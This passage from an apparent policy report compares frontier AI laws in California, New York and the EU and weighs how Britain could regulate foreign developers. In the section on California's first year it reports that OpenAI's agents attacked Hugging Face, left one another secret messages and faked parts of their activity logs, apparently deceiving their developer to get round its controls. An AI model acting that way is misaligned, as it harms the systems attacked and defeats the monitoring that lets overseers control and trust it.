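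Ireland's parliament did better in 2016, when its resolution creating a citizens' assembly required the government to reply in parliament to each recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, to say when the vote would be. The assembly's 99 members recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters removed it by 66% to 34%. A 2019 decree in Belgium's small German-speaking community goes further. It set up a permanent citizens' council and requires the parliament to debate assemblies' recommendations in public and give reasons for rejecting any.

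A British AI Act could give the minister three months to answer each recommendation from a citizens' assembly and explain any refusal, and then require a Commons debate and vote. A court could enforce the deadline and order the minister to reconsider a reply that ignored the evidence, but it would not decide whether the assembly was right. The recommendations would still be advisory, but ministers could no longer quietly ignore them.

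To make an assembly's decision more than advice, the Act would have to change what happens when politicians do nothing. Suppose an assembly sets a limit on how much the release of a model may add to the risk to hospitals. The regulator would have to apply that limit unless the Commons voted within sixty days to replace it. MPs would keep the final say, as they should, because nobody elected the assembly. But they could overrule it only in a recorded vote, which their constituents could hold against them at the next election.

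## What binding laws abroad have done and how far a national law reaches

A risk limit that Parliament sets will protect hospitals only if developers obey it, and most frontier developers are abroad. California and the European Union already have binding rules for these companies, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Their record is short, but it gives some idea of what a British Act could achieve.

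### Three laws compared

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains most of the final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes the powers and penalties in the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

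| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the main duties cover | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk summaries with each release; report to the state on internal use | The same, and register with the state | Document the model and summarise its training data; above the threshold, also test it and reduce serious risks |
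| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office makes rules | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

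An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of these chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, so it covers more models.

The revenue test in the two American laws spares start-ups, but it also leaves an enforcement gap. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large companies.

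### California's first year

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds and how it manages risks from internal use. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company with the cyber model could therefore raise its threshold for danger and then release the model, and no state official could stop it.

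*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends this approach. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or be too late if they wait, so the law makes companies produce evidence that later laws can build on. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is sound if the state checks what companies tell it and legislators learn enough to write the next law, but there was little sign of either in the first year.

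The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework required further safeguards for such a model. OpenAI read the framework more narrowly and said it was "confident in our compliance". A company that writes its own rules can leave them vague and later dispute what they require.

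Even a proven violation of California's SB 53 would cost Anthropic little. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which the company took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. As of early December, California did not appear to have fined anyone under the law.

OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, which was a harder test of the law. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a death, an injury or $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

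In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI in a test that was arguably not designed to make them do so. The greater risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to prove, since the attack did limited damage. On 10 August a state official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

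Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make the deception much easier to prove, so California had a better case for demanding a report than its official suggested. It would still have had to show the greater risk.

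Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic fault in the design. A company only has to report an incident if it first judges that the incident shows increased risk, even though reporting is meant to let others make that judgement. The report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

Neither legislators nor voters can easily tell whether the law is working. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual report on incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

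Other laws gave officials more leverage over OpenAI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August to demand answers, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Later that month, Alabama announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

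The hack also changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the hack. By August 2026 OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

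Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill by executive order in September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws creating a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) went further, recommending state-written safety standards, compulsory outside testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These new duties would need legislation.

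### New York's weaker law

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final version. It barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

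The final text closely follows California's law and leaves out the ban on dangerous releases. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The ban was the only clause that would have applied directly to the release of the cyber model. Hochul had a point about it, because "unreasonable risk" gives an engineer little guidance, but legislators could have let a regulator define the term instead of deleting the ban.

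New York improved on California in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company gains less by investigating slowly. Large developers must pay for the office that administers the Act, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts but not the model's safety, so the filing requirement is not a safety licence.

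New York has started hiring ahead of the January deadline. The state's financial regulator has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Two legislators had proposed tougher rules in October, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law with the same narrow definition of an incident.

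### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU has powers that neither American state has. If the London developer offered its cyber model in France, the Commission could demand its documents, test the model, order the company to reduce the risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the evaluators' access can extend to source code. A developer doesn't need approval before release, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials should at least know the model exists.

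According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply wherever the company is based, and a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, developers could follow a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

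In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It kept the powers over general-purpose models in place and added a ban, from 2 December, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also notes that in January the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

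The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer in the first four months of its new powers. This is unsurprising, because its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. An order to restrict a model could come sooner, but nobody yet knows how quickly the AI Office can act or whether it would be willing to use that power against a large American company.

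### What Washington has done

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most federal action depends on the president and his agencies. President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest models. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

British peers disagreed about whether a June 2026 executive order made the review of frontier models compulsory. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if an Act of Congress gives the president that power, as the Defense Production Act of 1950 did for the reports Biden required. In November Newsom's office still described Washington's approach as mainly voluntary. Newsom opposes Trump and wanted to make California look good by comparison, but his description fits the absence of any new federal Act. A voluntary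 review can still influence companies, because few want to offend an administration that buys their products and controls their exports.

A second dispute concerns state AI laws. A presidential order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge those that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The president cannot cancel a state law himself, but Congress can override one and a court can strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal Act could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

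A 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. It has not become law.

The Federal Trade Commission has used its existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can punish a company that lies about safety, but a company that honestly describes a dangerous model may not have deceived anyone. Members of Congress had meanwhile asked OpenAI for important records and received little.

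| Measure | Who decided on it | What legislators can do now |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State legislatures, with the governor's signature | Amend them, and read annual anonymised reports |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments | Question the Commission, or dismiss all of it by a two-thirds vote |
| June 2026 order on frontier models | The president | Pass an Act to replace it, or refuse to fund it |
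| December 2025 order on state laws | The president | Decide whether federal law should override the states |
| Federal Trade Commission's demands | The agency, under an old Act of Congress | Question the commissioners, or change their powers |

Legislators were slow to pass the laws, and governors weakened two of them. But only another vote or a court can remove the laws, whereas the next president can quickly revoke both orders.

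### How a country can reach a foreign developer

Britain could set conditions on access to its market, as the EU does. A developer in San Francisco would have to give a British regulator its test results before selling a model to British customers. Britain would not need the American government's permission, because the duty would apply to the sale.

Fines are harder to collect from a company with no money in the country. Courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. The American Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022, and the two sides were still arguing over jurisdiction in 2025. In August 2025, the American website 4chan filed a lawsuit in the United States against Ofcom, which enforces the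 UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom fined the site £20,000 that October, and it refused to pay.

The law is easier to enforce against large developers because they have British customers, offices and bank accounts. An Act could require each of them to appoint a UK subsidiary that must answer the regulator's questions and is liable for fines. But the subsidiary might be only a sales office, with no copy of the model and no say over its release. The law should therefore make the parent company liable as well, and let the regulator suspend sales if it doesn't receive documents it has requested.

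A regulator could also act through cloud companies by ordering a British data centre to stop running a model, but the developer could then serve British customers from Ireland or Virginia. The Online Safety Act already lets courts order payment firms and internet providers to cut off a website, and Parliament could extend this to AI services. Determined users would get round such a block, and hospitals that relied on the model would lose access to it.

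Procurement is quicker because ministers can use it without a new Act. The government could refuse to buy models from any developer that withheld them from AISI. This would put pressure on companies that want public contracts, but Parliament would have no say in the terms. A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

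### What the British market is worth

Whether developers would withhold their best models from Britain, as the Business Secretary fears, depends partly on how much profit they make there. Suppose a developer earns £50 billion a year worldwide, of which 4%, or £2 billion, comes from Britain. After paying the costs of serving British customers, it keeps 30% of the £2 billion, or £600 million.

A fine at the EU's maximum rate of 3% of worldwide turnover would be £1.5 billion, or two and a half years of British profit. At the 10% rate in Sobel's draft bill it would be £5 billion, more than eight years' profit. Leaving Britain would cost the company less than staying and breaking the law if

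p × f > u × m

where p is the chance of a maximum fine in any year, f is the fine as a share of turnover, u is Britain's share of turnover and m is the profit margin there. Here u × m is 1.2%. With a 3% fine, the company would rather leave than keep breaking the law if it thought the chance of being fined was above 40% a year. With a 10% fine, the figure falls to 12%. The company's size makes no difference, because both sides of the formula grow with its turnover.

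The company can also obey, and it will if obeying costs less than £600 million a year. A larger fine cannot make it spend more than that to obey, because it can always leave.

Suppose delaying a new model by a month would cost its developer £1 billion in profit worldwide. If Britain required the company to delay the model everywhere, the company would save money by leaving Britain. A delay only for British customers would cost it roughly £40 million, and it would probably comply. A British law can therefore realistically control a model's release in Britain, but not worldwide.

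The calculation leaves out many factors. Google DeepMind would be reluctant to leave its London headquarters, and a company might accept a loss in Britain to discourage larger countries from copying British rules. Past behaviour suggests that developers are more likely to delay a product launch than to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in Britain.

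Delay also carries a risk. If the company sold the cyber model everywhere except Britain, criminals abroad could use it to attack British hospitals, but the hospitals' security staff could not use it to find flaws in their systems first. A regulator that blocks general sale should still be able to allow defenders limited access.

### Open-weight models and foreign laboratories

Market access gives Britain almost no leverage over a developer that publishes its model and earns nothing here. Its u in the formula is zero, so it loses nothing by ignoring the law. Parliament could forbid British firms to host the model or build products on it, and most would obey, but criminals would already have copies. Wiener, who spent years trying to regulate developers in his own state, concedes that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can download so many overseas models.

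The EU has the same problem with open-weight models. It exempts them from some of its paperwork unless they cross the threshold for serious risk, above which the full duties apply. But an order to withdraw such a model can reach only the developer's website and companies that host copies in Europe.

A model in use only inside an American laboratory is also largely beyond British law. Parliament could still require any developer that sells a model in Britain to report on the unreleased models it uses internally. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to tell a British regulator about the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, or stop selling its other products in Britain. The regulator would struggle to verify these reports, because a British inspector has no right to enter a building in San Francisco. If a company left a model out of its report, the regulator would probably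 learn of it only from a whistleblower or an American official.

American officials may not be free to share incident reports with Britain. SB 53 lets California pass them to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones if its officials interpret the phrase broadly. The EU AI Act is more useful because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, Article 78(5) allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Britain could seek such an agreement now and offer AISI's expertise in return. This would require few resources and would not depend on the US government.

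### The 2027 G20 presidency

The developer would have more to lose if countries acted together. If countries that accounted for 30% of its turnover imposed the same condition, it would have £4.5 billion of annual profit at stake, and a worldwide delay costing £1 billion would be cheaper. This is the best argument for Burnham's plan to seek common rules through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 after the United States.

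The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all frontier developers, including those that publish open-weight models. But the G20 works by consensus, and it has no inspectors and no power to make binding law. Britain would need both the United States and China to accept any text, and neither is likely to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories soon.

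The G20 has helped coordinate national laws on tax. In 2021 its leaders endorsed a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and dozens of countries, including Britain, then wrote it into law. The United States did not, and in January 2026 it obtained an exemption for its multinationals from the main rules. A similar exemption for American AI developers would remove most of the benefit of an international agreement on AI.

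A modest agreement would have a better chance. Members could adopt one definition of a reportable incident, broader than California's, and promise to warn one another quickly. They could also adopt common technical standards for tests, which AISI is already helping to draft. Developers would benefit from one set of tests instead of twenty, and governments that wanted to halt a model could share the evidence.

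Parliament's say would depend on the form of the agreement. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against ratification, ministers must give reasons for going ahead and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can repeat the vote indefinitely. An objection from the Lords only requires ministers to give reasons. Neither House can amend the treaty, the Act does not guarantee a debate, and the Commons has never used this power to block a treaty.

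A G20 declaration is not a treaty, so even these treaty rules would not apply. Ministers could, for example, agree to accept American safety tests in place of British ones and tell MPs afterwards. The European Parliament has a legal right to information at every stage of EU treaty negotiations, and many treaties need its consent. US treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though presidents often avoid this by making agreements under their own authority.

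Without new legislation, British ministers could publish their aims before the G20 talks begin, show drafts to a select committee in confidence, and promise a Commons vote before the Prime Minister commits the country to anything. But an international agreement does not by itself change British law, so ministers would still need an Act to carry out a promise to inspect models or halt releases. The bill would give MPs their first chance to amend the terms.
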